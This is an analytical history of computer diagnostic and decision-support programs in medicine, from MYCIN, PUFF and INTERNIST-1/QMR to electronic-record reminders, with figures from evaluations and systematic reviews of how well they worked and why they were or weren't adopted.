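Their main reasons were practical. As *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* recounts, a doctor considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. MYCIN also ran on a shared research computer, and when it was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Typing was another burden, and the instructions in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, a session from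 June 1978, had to explain which keys deleted a character, a word or a line.

The developers also doubted that doctors would feel any need for the program. They had evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices.

MYCIN also needed rules for more kinds of infection, but money for that work was hard to find, and two of the project's physicians, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. The existing rules needed updating too, because within five years new antibiotics had made much of the program's advice out of date.

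Finally, the developers were partly doing computer science research. They had found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to work on them in a new system rather than study how to introduce the old one. They admit that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort.

MYCIN's developers predicted that doctors would reject the program but did not test the prediction, so doctors never actually rejected it. The prediction was reasonable, since many doctors who used the Leeds program found five minutes at a computer too long.

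Fear of lawsuits is a popular but poor explanation for why MYCIN stayed out of hospitals. The developers gave other reasons in their detailed account of the decision and did not mention liability. They were aware of the issue, since Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the unanswered questions, and Shortliffe and Clancey named liability as a barrier for the field as a whole. But two related programs, PUFF and ONCOCIN, went into clinical use at about the same time, and both left the final decision to a doctor, as MYCIN would have done. Liability may still have worried some doctors or hospitals.

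### What doctors said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about computer consultation systems. The doctors rated possible features on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). They rated the ability to explain advice highest, with an average of 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, with 1.14. They did not demand perfection, rating "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45. They gave their lowest rating, −0.80, to a system becoming the standard for acceptable practice.

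A second set of questions covered the systems' possible effects on medical practice. On average, the doctors thought serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice claims, were somewhat unlikely. But they expected patients to blame the computer for mistakes, and they feared more government control. They considered it least likely that the systems would waste their time.

That last answer does not fit the experience with the Leeds program. Doctors also ranked "little effort" to learn or use a system only ninth of the 15 features. Nearly half of them had no experience with computers, so many were probably imagining what a consultation would be like. The sample was also likely to favor medical computing. Of the 146 doctors, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on the subject, and the other 61 came from a group of Stanford-affiliated doctors, of whom 41% replied.

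Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their survey measured opinions, so it cannot confirm how doctors would behave. Their first recommendation to developers was that a system should replace something doctors already do, so that it takes no extra time.

### ONCOCIN and the paper form

The Stanford group followed this principle in ONCOCIN, a program for cancer patients whose chemotherapy followed an experimental plan, or protocol. Each protocol was a document with detailed instructions on drugs and doses, so the team had a ready-made source of rules. Before building the system, they studied how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic and showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience.

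Doctors in the clinic already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen, and doctors entered the results with a 21-key pad. They could fill in the items in any order and leave most of them blank. Meanwhile, a second part of the program worked out the treatment, so a recommendation was usually ready when the doctor finished. The doctor could accept or change it.

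The session took five to seven minutes, at least as long as a consultation with the Leeds program, but it replaced the paper form.

Doctors began limited use of the program in May 1981. They soon objected to interruptions for extra questions and to having to justify trivial dose changes, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team corrected both problems and added a printer that produced the doctor's progress note, which saved dictation and immediately made the system more attractive.

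In 1985 Kent and colleagues reported that doctors collected more complete data with ONCOCIN, and Hickam and colleagues found that experts rated its treatment advice as broadly comparable to the doctors' own decisions. Both results are encouraging, but neither is evidence that patients lived longer or suffered fewer side effects.

ONCOCIN remained an exception to the clinic's routine because it covered only some patients and protocols. A data manager was also on hand whenever it was running, to train doctors and keep the records current. Like MYCIN, it was partly a research project, and *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* gives its aims as advancing AI and producing a useful clinical tool. The developers expected to integrate it fully into the clinic within a few years. SUMEX-AIM, the Stanford computing project that supported this work, was still reporting on ONCOCIN as research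 after applying for renewed funding in 1985.

### PUFF and the lung-function report

PUFF had a more modest task and was used more in routine practice. It interpreted breathing tests at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, where a specialist had previously studied each set of measurements and dictated a report. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (*PUFF*, 1983) built it with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's reasoning software without the medical rules. They later rewrote it in a simpler programming language so that it could run on the hospital's own computer.

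One PUFF rule gives suggestive evidence (0.5) of moderate airway obstruction when a patient's airflow in the middle of a forced breath is 35% to 45% of the predicted value and the total volume breathed out is above 80% of its predicted value. The first version of PUFF had 64 such rules, and the hospital version had about 400.

PUFF drafted its reports from laboratory measurements that were already in a computer, so nobody had to answer questions. The specialist checked each report, edited it if necessary and signed it. The hospital began using PUFF in 1979, for about ten patients a day, and by 1983 it had interpreted more than 4,000 cases. Specialists accepted about 85% of the reports unchanged. Most of the rest needed only a sentence comparing the results with an earlier visit, which PUFF could not supply.

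Aikins and colleagues attribute PUFF's acceptance to its consistent accuracy, reports detailed enough for specialists to spot mistakes, and the time it saved compared with dictation. It also fitted the laboratory's workflow and required very little extra effort from technicians.

MYCIN and PUFF both applied if–then rules in much the same way, so their reasoning method cannot explain why only PUFF entered routine care. The most obvious differences are that PUFF needed no typing from doctors and did a job they already had to do. But PUFF's problem was also easier, because nearly everything it needed came from one laboratory, whereas a patient with an infection might have several other diseases that MYCIN had no rules for.

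The 85% acceptance rate measures how often specialists accepted PUFF's reports, but not how many mistakes they overlooked. A busy reader may approve a plausible report that is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. PUFF's use did not show that patients did better, but it did show that a hospital would keep using an expert system that saved its specialists work.

### The 1987 critique of rules

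By 1987, few if any programs were actively advising doctors on difficult diagnoses. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits blamed much of this on the programs' reasoning. They argued that a field as broad as internal medicine was too complex to capture in rules. Adding a seemingly independent rule can change the effect of others, so the person writing the rules has to anticipate every interaction. The builders of PUFF had run into this problem even in their small field.

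They also argued that rules record what experts do but not why. Rule-based programs had succeeded in industry, for example in finding faults in telephone lines, because those fields were limited and a mistake mattered less than a wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient. They were no more satisfied with programs that matched patients to stored disease profiles, such as INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine.

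Researchers proposed giving programs knowledge of how diseases cause symptoms. Such a program could, for example, detect that a patient's reported blood loss was too small to explain the severity of the anaemia, and search for another cause. But this reasoning was so slow that researchers had to reserve it for the harder parts of a case.

The critique convincingly explains why developers could not keep adding rules until MYCIN covered all of medicine, but it is less convincing on why the program went unused. MYCIN performed well within its specialty, and its developers shelved it largely because consultations would have been slow and inconvenient. A program with a more detailed model of disease would have needed at least as much information about the patient, and someone would still have had to enter it.

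Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits thought it possible that reliable general consultation programs, able to give doctors substantial help, would exist by 2000, but highly unlikely that they would arrive much sooner. In the meantime, they suggested using computers to criticise a doctor's plan, which is easier than producing one. The ONCOCIN team was already experimenting with a version that would comment on the doctor's choice of treatment and offer its own advice only on request.

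## INTERNIST-1, QMR and general diagnosis by computer, 1973 to 1999

The Leeds program chose among seven diagnoses, and MYCIN advised only on infections. But an internist often can't tell at first what kind of illness a patient has, and many patients have several illnesses at once. At the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed INTERNIST-1 to diagnose illnesses across all of internal medicine.

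Myers had chaired the university's department of medicine and was famous for solving difficult cases. Pople, a computer scientist, studied his reasoning by having him think aloud. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes their first program, which reasoned from the mechanisms of disease. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and they gave it up after a year. In 1973, when Miller joined as a medical student, they turned to a simpler method that matched patients with stored disease profiles.

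### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each disease profile listed the findings that could occur with the disease and gave each one two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding pointed to that disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. Miller compares evoking strength to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which rated how important it was to explain that finding in any patient who had it.

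The program converted these ratings into points. Some entries from the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation that results from heavy drinking, show how this worked:

| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency | Points if present | Points if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of chronic alcoholism | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | 2 | 4 | +10 | −15 |
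| Jaundice | 1 | 3 | +4 | −7 |
| Fever | 0 | 4 | +1 | −15 |
| Loss of appetite | 0 | 4 | +1 | −15 |
| Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells) on biopsy | 3 | 3 | +20 | −7 |

Fever added only one point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis because so many illnesses cause it, but its absence subtracted 15 because most patients with the disease have it. A finding that occurs in no other disease had an evoking strength of 5 and added 80 points. The program also subtracted between 2 and 40 points for each of the patient's findings that the disease could not explain, depending on the finding's import.

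Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism, a tender abdomen, jaundice and fever. If we ignore the rest of the profile, these findings add 10 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 25 points. A normal appetite subtracts 15. An unexplained finding of import 3 would subtract another 10, bringing the score to 0. Mallory bodies on a biopsy would then raise it to 20.

INTERNIST-1 judged the leading disease by how far its score exceeded those of its competitors. Two diseases were competitors if, together, they explained no more of the findings than the better of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. The program settled on the leading disease if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than a single decisive finding was worth. If the gap was smaller, the program asked questions, and it asked all the useful ones about history and physical examination before moving on to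 expensive or invasive tests.

After reaching a diagnosis, INTERNIST-1 set aside every finding the disease could explain and started again on the rest. It gave bonus points to diseases linked to the one it had just diagnosed. In a sample case, a woman over 55 had jaundice, an enlarged liver and fluid in her abdomen. The program first diagnosed chronic active hepatitis, then accounted for the fluid, and finally diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance that liver disease can cause.

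Myers took most of the knowledge from published research rather than from memory. A finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it. The frequencies came from the same literature, but the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

### What the profiles could not represent

INTERNIST-1 had no way to record the order in which symptoms appeared. In Miller's example, a patient with appendicitis may have pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had fever and lower right pain for a long time before any pain around the navel. The user would enter the same findings for both patients, except that the pain would be acute for one and chronic for the other.

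The program also handled severity and anatomy poorly. In one case, a swollen pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach. It could not tell this from pressure by the liver, and wrongly diagnosed liver cancer.

The profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, but INTERNIST-1 treated it as a result of the encephalopathy and did not look for another cause. The program's most common fault in its 1982 evaluation was attributing a finding to the wrong disease, which it did six times.

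INTERNIST-1 double-counted evidence, as the Leeds program and MYCIN did. Patients with a raised level of one form of the pigment bilirubin in their blood usually also have it in their urine, but INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both findings. Miller and colleagues noted that this gave the most common explanation too much of an advantage.

### The test on 19 hospital cases

Miller and colleagues evaluated INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In these case conferences, an expert discussant reasons through the written record before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. The team gave INTERNIST-1 the information the discussants had received and compared its diagnoses with theirs and with those of the clinicians who had treated the patients. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

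| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, ranked first but left open | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses stated definitely | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnoses ranked first but left open | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the clinicians 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). It made fewer definite mistakes than either group of doctors, and the clinicians, the discussants or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that it missed. This was impressive for a program covering so much of medicine, but it was no better than the treating clinicians and well behind the expert discussants.

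The choice of cases also helped the program. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases and excluded 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. Excluding them was reasonable for a test of the reasoning method, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot know whether the disease is in the knowledge base. The team estimated that it covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If INTERNIST-1 found 58% of those and none of the others, it would find a little over 40% overall.

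Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use. It therefore differs from MYCIN, which doctors did not adopt even though it performed at expert level.

### The work of using and maintaining it

INTERNIST-1 would have been hard to use even if it had been more accurate. According to Miller, a case typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, type them in and wait while it worked through the case. The program ran on the SUMEX-AIM research computer at Stanford, and only people with an account there could use it directly.

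The knowledge base had taken 15 person-years by 1982, and Miller puts the total by 2010 at about 50. For each new disease, a contributor read 50 to 250 articles, which usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. Myers and his colleagues then reviewed each disease's profile, which had 85 findings on average, and tested it on cases.

Updating a profile was easier, because only about 1% to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease changed each year. Miller contrasts this with treatments, which can go out of date within a few years, as MYCIN's antibiotics did. A program that also recommended treatment for every disease would have needed far more maintenance.

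Pople began work on a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent time, severity and the causes of findings, as critics such as Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wanted. But Myers would have had to rebuild the knowledge base, and published case reports rarely described the course or severity of an illness consistently. Myers said that he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred to give.

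### The "Greek Oracle" and QMR

Miller and Myers kept the existing knowledge base and changed how doctors would use it. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers' excessive ambition had contributed to doctors' poor acceptance of their programs. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor hands over the whole case, answers the program's questions and waits for a verdict. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* summarises two objections, that the model wasted the doctor's skill as an observer and that it gave the doctor too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge. Miller adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. They may only want to check one idea or make sure they have not forgotten a possibility.

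Hardly any practising doctor could have logged on to INTERNIST-1, so its history is weak evidence that doctors disliked getting finished answers from a program. Specialists accepted PUFF's finished answers, which, unlike INTERNIST-1's, saved them work and were easy to check.

Miller and Masarie's alternative was Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer and could be used in three ways. As an electronic textbook, it could list the most common findings in a disease or, for example, the diseases that resemble gout. It could also suggest what might link a few puzzling findings. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR produced 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. Finally, it could analyse a full case, as INTERNIST-1 had done, or criticise a doctor's proposed diagnosis.

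QMR's simpler functions could help within seconds or a few minutes, as Miller says, but full cases could still take hours. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, reviewed 36 articles on general diagnostic programs and found times of up to 240 minutes per case for QMR, compared with 30 for DXplain and 22 for Meditel, two competitors.

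QMR was also hard to learn. The team demonstrated it to members of the American College of Physicians and found that doctors expected functions it lacked and overlooked others that it had. Even very capable clinicians needed more than a one-hour lecture. They had to work through problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

### Four programs on 105 cases

By the early 1990s several general diagnostic programs were on sale. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. DXplain came from Massachusetts General Hospital and, like QMR, weighed the associations between findings and diseases. Iliad calculated a probability for each disease. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each.

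The programs included the correct diagnosis in their lists in 52% to 71% of cases, and none was best on every measure. Riches and colleagues explain that studies of this kind usually count a case as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the program's list, which favors programs that produce long lists. In other studies they reviewed, QMR and Meditel averaged more than 40 diagnoses per case.

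The experts considered only 19% to 37% of the programs' suggestions relevant, so a doctor would have had to dismiss at least three out of every five. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. Still, each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. This is good evidence that a program could usefully remind doctors of possible diagnoses, even if it could not be trusted to choose among them.

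Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could recognise the useful suggestions and ignore the rest, but these physicians probably needed the least help.

### QMR on ordinary hospital patients

Cases chosen for their difficulty may understate how well a program would do in everyday practice. In a study published in 1999, researchers in Calgary, Canada, therefore looked at 1,144 consecutive patients on a teaching hospital's medical wards. They selected the 154 who had come in with an undiagnosed illness and later received a proven diagnosis. Two doctors who knew QMR but were not expert users entered only the information available at referral, without knowing the final diagnosis.

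One doctor found the correct diagnosis among QMR's top five suggestions in 62 cases (40%), and the other did so in 56 (36%). In the 137 cases where the knowledge base included the correct diagnosis, the rates were 45% and 41%, so gaps in the knowledge base explain only a small part of the failures. Riches and colleagues note that the correct diagnosis came first in 23% of cases. It appeared somewhere on the list in 65%, but sometimes far down. For a woman with an abscess near her ovary, it ranked 156th of more than 200.

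QMR had done much better in a test by Caratozzolo, who entered all the final information from 27 published cases, including the results of investigations. The correct diagnosis was in the program's top five 93% of the time. But doctors need suggestions before they have all the results, and QMR was much less accurate at that stage. The Calgary study did not report how often doctors had made the right diagnosis from the same early information, so it cannot show whether QMR was worse than they were.

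### Whether doctors did better with a program

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, compared the diagnoses that doctors and medical students made before and after consulting QMR or Iliad. They recruited 72 faculty physicians, 72 residents and 72 final-year medical students from three academic medical centres that had developed neither program. After training on one of the programs, each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases, listing possible diagnoses first unaided and then with the program's help.

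| | Number of case attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed before consultation | 764 | 39.5% |
| Correct diagnosis gained after consultation | 232 | 12.0% |
| Correct diagnosis lost after consultation | 117 | 6.0% |
| Correct diagnosis listed after consultation | 879 | 45.4% |

Participants dropped about one correct diagnosis they had already listed for every two they gained. The net improvement was just under six percentage points. Students improved more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than Iliad.

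Every participant answered unaided first and nobody reconsidered a case without a program, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The test also took place in a laboratory. Even if the whole gain was due to the programs, it applied only to hard cases. If 50 of every 1,000 patients posed a problem this difficult and doctors consulted a program for all 50, a gain of six percentage points would put the correct diagnosis on the doctor's list for three more patients.

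### How accurate the general programs were

Riches and colleagues calculated from 28 studies that general diagnostic programs listed the correct diagnosis about 70% of the time, although the results varied so widely that the average means little. The rates were 64% for QMR, 68% for DXplain and 62% for Iliad. Many of the studies selected their cases in ways that could bias the results.

*Diagnostic Support* (1999), a commentary on the INTERNIST-1 paper, states that some of these programs performed comparably to experts, but the evidence for this is weak. Seven studies in the review by Riches and colleagues compared a program with clinicians or students. Their combined results showed no clear difference, but were too uncertain to rule out a meaningful advantage for either side. In the 1982 test, the expert discussants clearly outperformed INTERNIST-1. The programs were probably about as good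 as ordinary doctors at including the right disease in a list of possibilities for a hard case, but much less useful for deciding which of those diseases the patient had.

Limited accuracy therefore explains the low use of these programs better than it explains that of MYCIN or PUFF's other contemporaries, but it isn't the only explanation. Only three of the 36 articles reviewed by Riches and colleagues reported using a program in real time, and data entry remained slow throughout the 1990s.

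Speed alone did not solve the problem. Isabel, a later web-based program, had the highest rate of correct diagnoses in the review and took from under a minute to six minutes per case. When clinicians had open access to it, only 7.9% said they used it more than once a week. Most patients are not hard to diagnose, so a tool for rare diagnostic puzzles would see little use even if it were quick and accurate. Low use alone would not make it a failure.

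### What became of QMR and DXplain

Once QMR worked, research funding agencies no longer regarded its upkeep as research. Masarie left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to start a company to sell QMR, and First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

Miller suspects that the company did not train its customers well enough for them to keep using the program. His experience with the College of Physicians makes this hypothesis plausible. Inadequate training cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the participants in Friedman and colleagues' study had been trained and still improved only modestly.

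DXplain survived as a web-based program, and its knowledge base has grown to more than 2,680 diseases. Riches and colleagues reviewed only one study of its use in hospital care. It found lower admission costs but no difference in how long patients stayed, and because it was observational, the program may not have caused the savings.

Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, ran DXplain on the same 36 cases that Friedman and colleagues had used. They compared it with early-2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are now long out of date. With laboratory results included, DXplain had the correct diagnosis among its top 25 in 26 cases, GPT-4 in 23 and Gemini in 21. The differences could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers came from the laboratory that develops DXplain. DXplain placed the correct diagnosis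 in its top five in 14 cases (39%), about the same rate as QMR had achieved in Calgary on different patients.

The language models read each case as written. For DXplain, six physicians first marked the relevant findings, and two team members then translated them into the program's vocabulary. In a sample of the cases, the three reviewers agreed on only 20% of the findings that any of them thought relevant. A program like this could therefore give different advice depending on which findings a doctor chose to enter. Feldman and colleagues have begun using a language model to extract findings from case descriptions and enter them into DXplain, which could remove much of this work.

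## Reminders and alerts in the medical record, 1976 to 2026

From the start, some developers avoided the need to enter findings by writing programs that used data already in the computer. These programs dealt with one small question at a time, such as whether a patient was due for a blood test, and they did enter everyday practice.

### McDonald's reminders

Clement McDonald, a physician at Indiana University, worked with an early computerised medical record. In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (1976), he tested 390 rules, most of them about conditions that drugs treat or cause. For example, if a patient took a diuretic, the program generated a reminder to check blood potassium, which many diuretics lower. Doctors did not have to use a computer, because the reminders appeared on a printed report and on the paper form for the visit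 (Tang, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*).

One group of residents (doctors in specialist training) received reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped. The residents took the suggested action in 51% of 327 cases with a reminder and in 22% of 385 cases without one. Neither their year of training nor the order of the two periods made a significant difference. If the reminders had taught the residents something lasting, those who had them first should have done better afterwards without them. McDonald concluded that many of the errors came from human limits in processing data rather than from faults that doctors could correct.

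A larger trial supports this explanation. In *Reminders to physicians from an introspective computer medical record*, McDonald and colleagues (1984) used 1,490 rules and followed 12,467 patients for two years. The 61 residents who received reminders acted on 49% of the indications, compared with 29% for the 54 who did not. How strongly residents intended to take each kind of action partly predicted what they did if they received reminders, but not if they didn't. For instance, both groups strongly intended to vaccinate. According to *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue*, residents with reminders responded to 46% of indications for a flu vaccine and 51% for a pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 20% and 14% for those without.

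Tang thinks doctors accepted the reminders because the rules matched what they already meant to do. That would also help explain why doctors were less willing to accept diagnostic programs. They can act on a reminder without admitting an error of judgement, but they have to change their minds to accept a different diagnosis.

The benefit to patients is less certain. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 1984 trial found no overall improvement in weight, blood pressure, hospital admissions or emergency visits. Winter admissions and emergency visits did fall among patients eligible for the flu or pneumococcal vaccine. That effect is plausible, but the researchers examined this subgroup only after the main analysis, which makes a chance finding more likely.

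### Antibiotic advice and electrocardiograms

HELP, the record system at a hospital in Salt Lake City, Utah, included an antibiotic program that did much the same job as MYCIN. The program could read test results, allergies and current drugs directly from the record, so doctors did not have to type in laboratory results.

*Retrospective Evaluation of Pharmacist Interventions on Use of Antimicrobials* summarises two studies of this work. Pestotnik and colleagues saw antibiotic costs and adverse drug reactions fall over seven years. Evans and colleagues found fewer prescriptions that did not match the infecting organism, fewer adverse reactions, lower costs and shorter hospital stays. Both studies compared the same hospital at different times, so other changes in care may have contributed, but they suggest that doctors would accept antibiotic advice from a computer when doing so took little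 effort.

The hospital's owner, Intermountain Health, still uses alerts to guide antibiotic treatment. *Interventions to optimize duration of antibiotic therapy and encourage oral transition* describes a system, in place since 2015, that alerts pharmacists as soon as a blood culture is positive. Specialist pharmacists also review the cases on weekdays. The alerts go to people whose job includes acting on them, not only to doctors busy with other work.

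Computer interpretation of electrocardiograms is even more familiar. An electrocardiogram is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The recording machine already has the signal, so software can measure the waves and print a suggested reading on the tracing. As with PUFF's lung-function reports, nobody has to enter findings, and the doctor can check the suggestion against the measurements.

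Trials in emergency departments tested related programs, which estimated whether the heart muscle was short of blood to help doctors decide which patients with possible heart trouble needed a hospital bed. Garg and colleagues describe two successful trials, by Pozen and colleagues in 1984 and by Selker and colleagues in 1998, in which unnecessary admissions to hospital or coronary care fell by 15%. Selker's trial, in ten hospitals, found no improvement in deaths or complications. Success did not require one, because the aim was to avoid needless admissions without harming anyone, but the trial may have been too small to detect a modest harm.

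Selker's team had less success in 2002, when they printed advice about clot-dissolving drugs on electrocardiograms at 28 hospitals. Prescribing did not improve in the main analysis, though it did in some later ones. Like McDonald's reminders, the advice used data already in the machine, answered a narrow question and reached doctors when they were deciding on treatment. Those conditions made a program easy to use but did not guarantee that it would change treatment.

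### What the trials found

Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 controlled trials from 1973 to 2004. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly.

| Type of program | Clinicians' performance improved | Patients' health improved |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 trials (40%) | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 (76%) | 0 of 1 |
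| Managing a known disease | 23 of 37 (62%) | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 (66%) | 2 of 19 |
| All | 62 of 97 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

Reminders succeeded almost twice as often as diagnostic programs, although ten diagnostic trials are too few for a precise comparison. Six of the ten failed, including Wellwood's trial of the Leeds program. One of the successful programs diagnosed a blocked bowel in an hour, compared with 16 hours with contrast X-rays, but patients did not leave hospital sooner or die less often.

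The low success rate for patients' health partly reflects small trials. Only 25 of the 100 trial reports included a calculation of how many patients were needed, and only nine of those calculations were based on a patient outcome. Some programs did help patients, though no trial found fewer deaths. In one trial, 70% of patients had their blood pressure under control with the program, compared with 52% without it.

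Trials run by a program's own developers also succeeded more often, 74% of the time compared with 28% for trials run by outsiders. Developers may have been less willing to publish failures, or they may have installed and supported their programs with more care. Either way, a hospital that bought a program could expect worse results than the published trials suggested.

Also in 2005, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for features that distinguished successful programs. Of the 70 trials they reviewed, 68% had improved practice. Success was more likely when:

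- advice appeared automatically as part of the clinician's workflow;
- the program recommended an action instead of only giving an assessment;
- advice arrived at the time and place of the decision;
- a computer generated the advice.

Of the 32 programs with all four features, 30 (94%) improved practice, compared with a little under half of the rest. This fits the histories of MYCIN and PUFF, but Kawamoto and colleagues compared different programs in different clinics. Nobody had randomised the features, so the teams that built automatic advice may also have done other things well.

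A later and larger analysis did not confirm the most important of these findings. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 randomised trials and found no significant link between success and either automatic advice or advice at the time of care. Programs that displayed advice inside an electronic record or ordering system were less likely to succeed than others (odds ratio 0.37, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.80). Roshanov and colleagues suggest that a prompt may be less effective when it appears alongside many others.

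By then, such prompts were spreading quickly in the United States. Fewer than 10% of hospitals had electronic health records in 2008. A 2009 law offered payments for adopting them, and by 2015 three quarters of hospitals had at least a basic system. Because hospitals and doctors had to use some decision rules and drug-allergy alerts to qualify for the money, the spread of alerts is weak evidence that clinicians found them valuable.

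### The size of the average effect

In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) used 122 trials with 1.2 million patients to calculate how much improvement a hospital can expect, which a count of successful trials does not measure. They included only advice shown on screen within the clinician's usual system and excluded specialised diagnostic programs.

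On average, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so the typical program would raise the figure to about 45%, leaving more than half of patients without it. *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback to improve adherence* cites a similar result, a median gain of 4.2%, from an earlier review of reminders by Shojania and colleagues.

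Thirty of the trials reported a clinical result as a percentage, such as the share of patients who reached a blood pressure target or avoided a blood clot. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. We would expect a small improvement when care changes only slightly. If a treatment prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, a reminder that gets 58 more patients in 1,000 onto the treatment will prevent about one heart attack. For a cheap measure with proven benefits, such as a vaccine, reminders may still be well worth using across a whole population.

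Results also varied widely between trials. A quarter reported gains of 10 points or more, and one reported 62. McDonald's trials, with gains of 20 to 29 points, would have been near the top. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients had previously received the recommended care, but these factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement was still largely a matter of trial and error.

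An editorial summarised by SPS, an NHS pharmacy advice service, blamed the difficulty of building good decision support within commercial record systems. The evidence for this is weak, since Kwan and colleagues found no larger effects at institutions with their own mature systems.

Reviews by Jain and colleagues and by Taj and colleagues found that few randomised trials of newer AI tools have measured patients' health, so it is not yet clear whether better software would do more.

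### Guidelines that doctors rarely opened

*Effect of computerised evidence based guidelines on management of asthma and angina* (Eccles, McColl and colleagues, 2002) describes a trial in 60 general practices in north-east England that illustrates how advice inside the record can fail. The trial included only practices whose doctors already used computers during consultations. Two software suppliers built the guidelines into their record systems. Half the practices received the asthma guideline and half the angina guideline, and each group served as the comparison for the other condition.

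The guideline program read the patient's record, offered a choice of situations, such as a routine review or a sudden worsening of asthma, and then suggested treatment. At first it started whenever a doctor opened an eligible patient's record. After four months of feedback from the practices, the team changed it to start only when someone entered a code for the disease.

The program had no significant effect on consultations, tests, prescribing or patients' own reports of their health, because doctors hardly used it. In the usage logs, the median number of active uses, meaning those that went beyond the first screen, was zero for much of the study. Eccles and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a change of ten percentage points, so it could have missed an effect as small as the average that Kwan and colleagues later found. But with so little use, the program is unlikely to have had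 even that effect.

Although the data were already in the computer, the guideline was awkward to use. Doctors could not reach every part of the record from inside it, and they had to start again if they left it. Many patients with asthma or angina had also come about something else, such as arthritis or depression. Unlike McDonald's reminders, which took a moment to read, this program required the doctor to work through a disease that might not be the reason for the visit.

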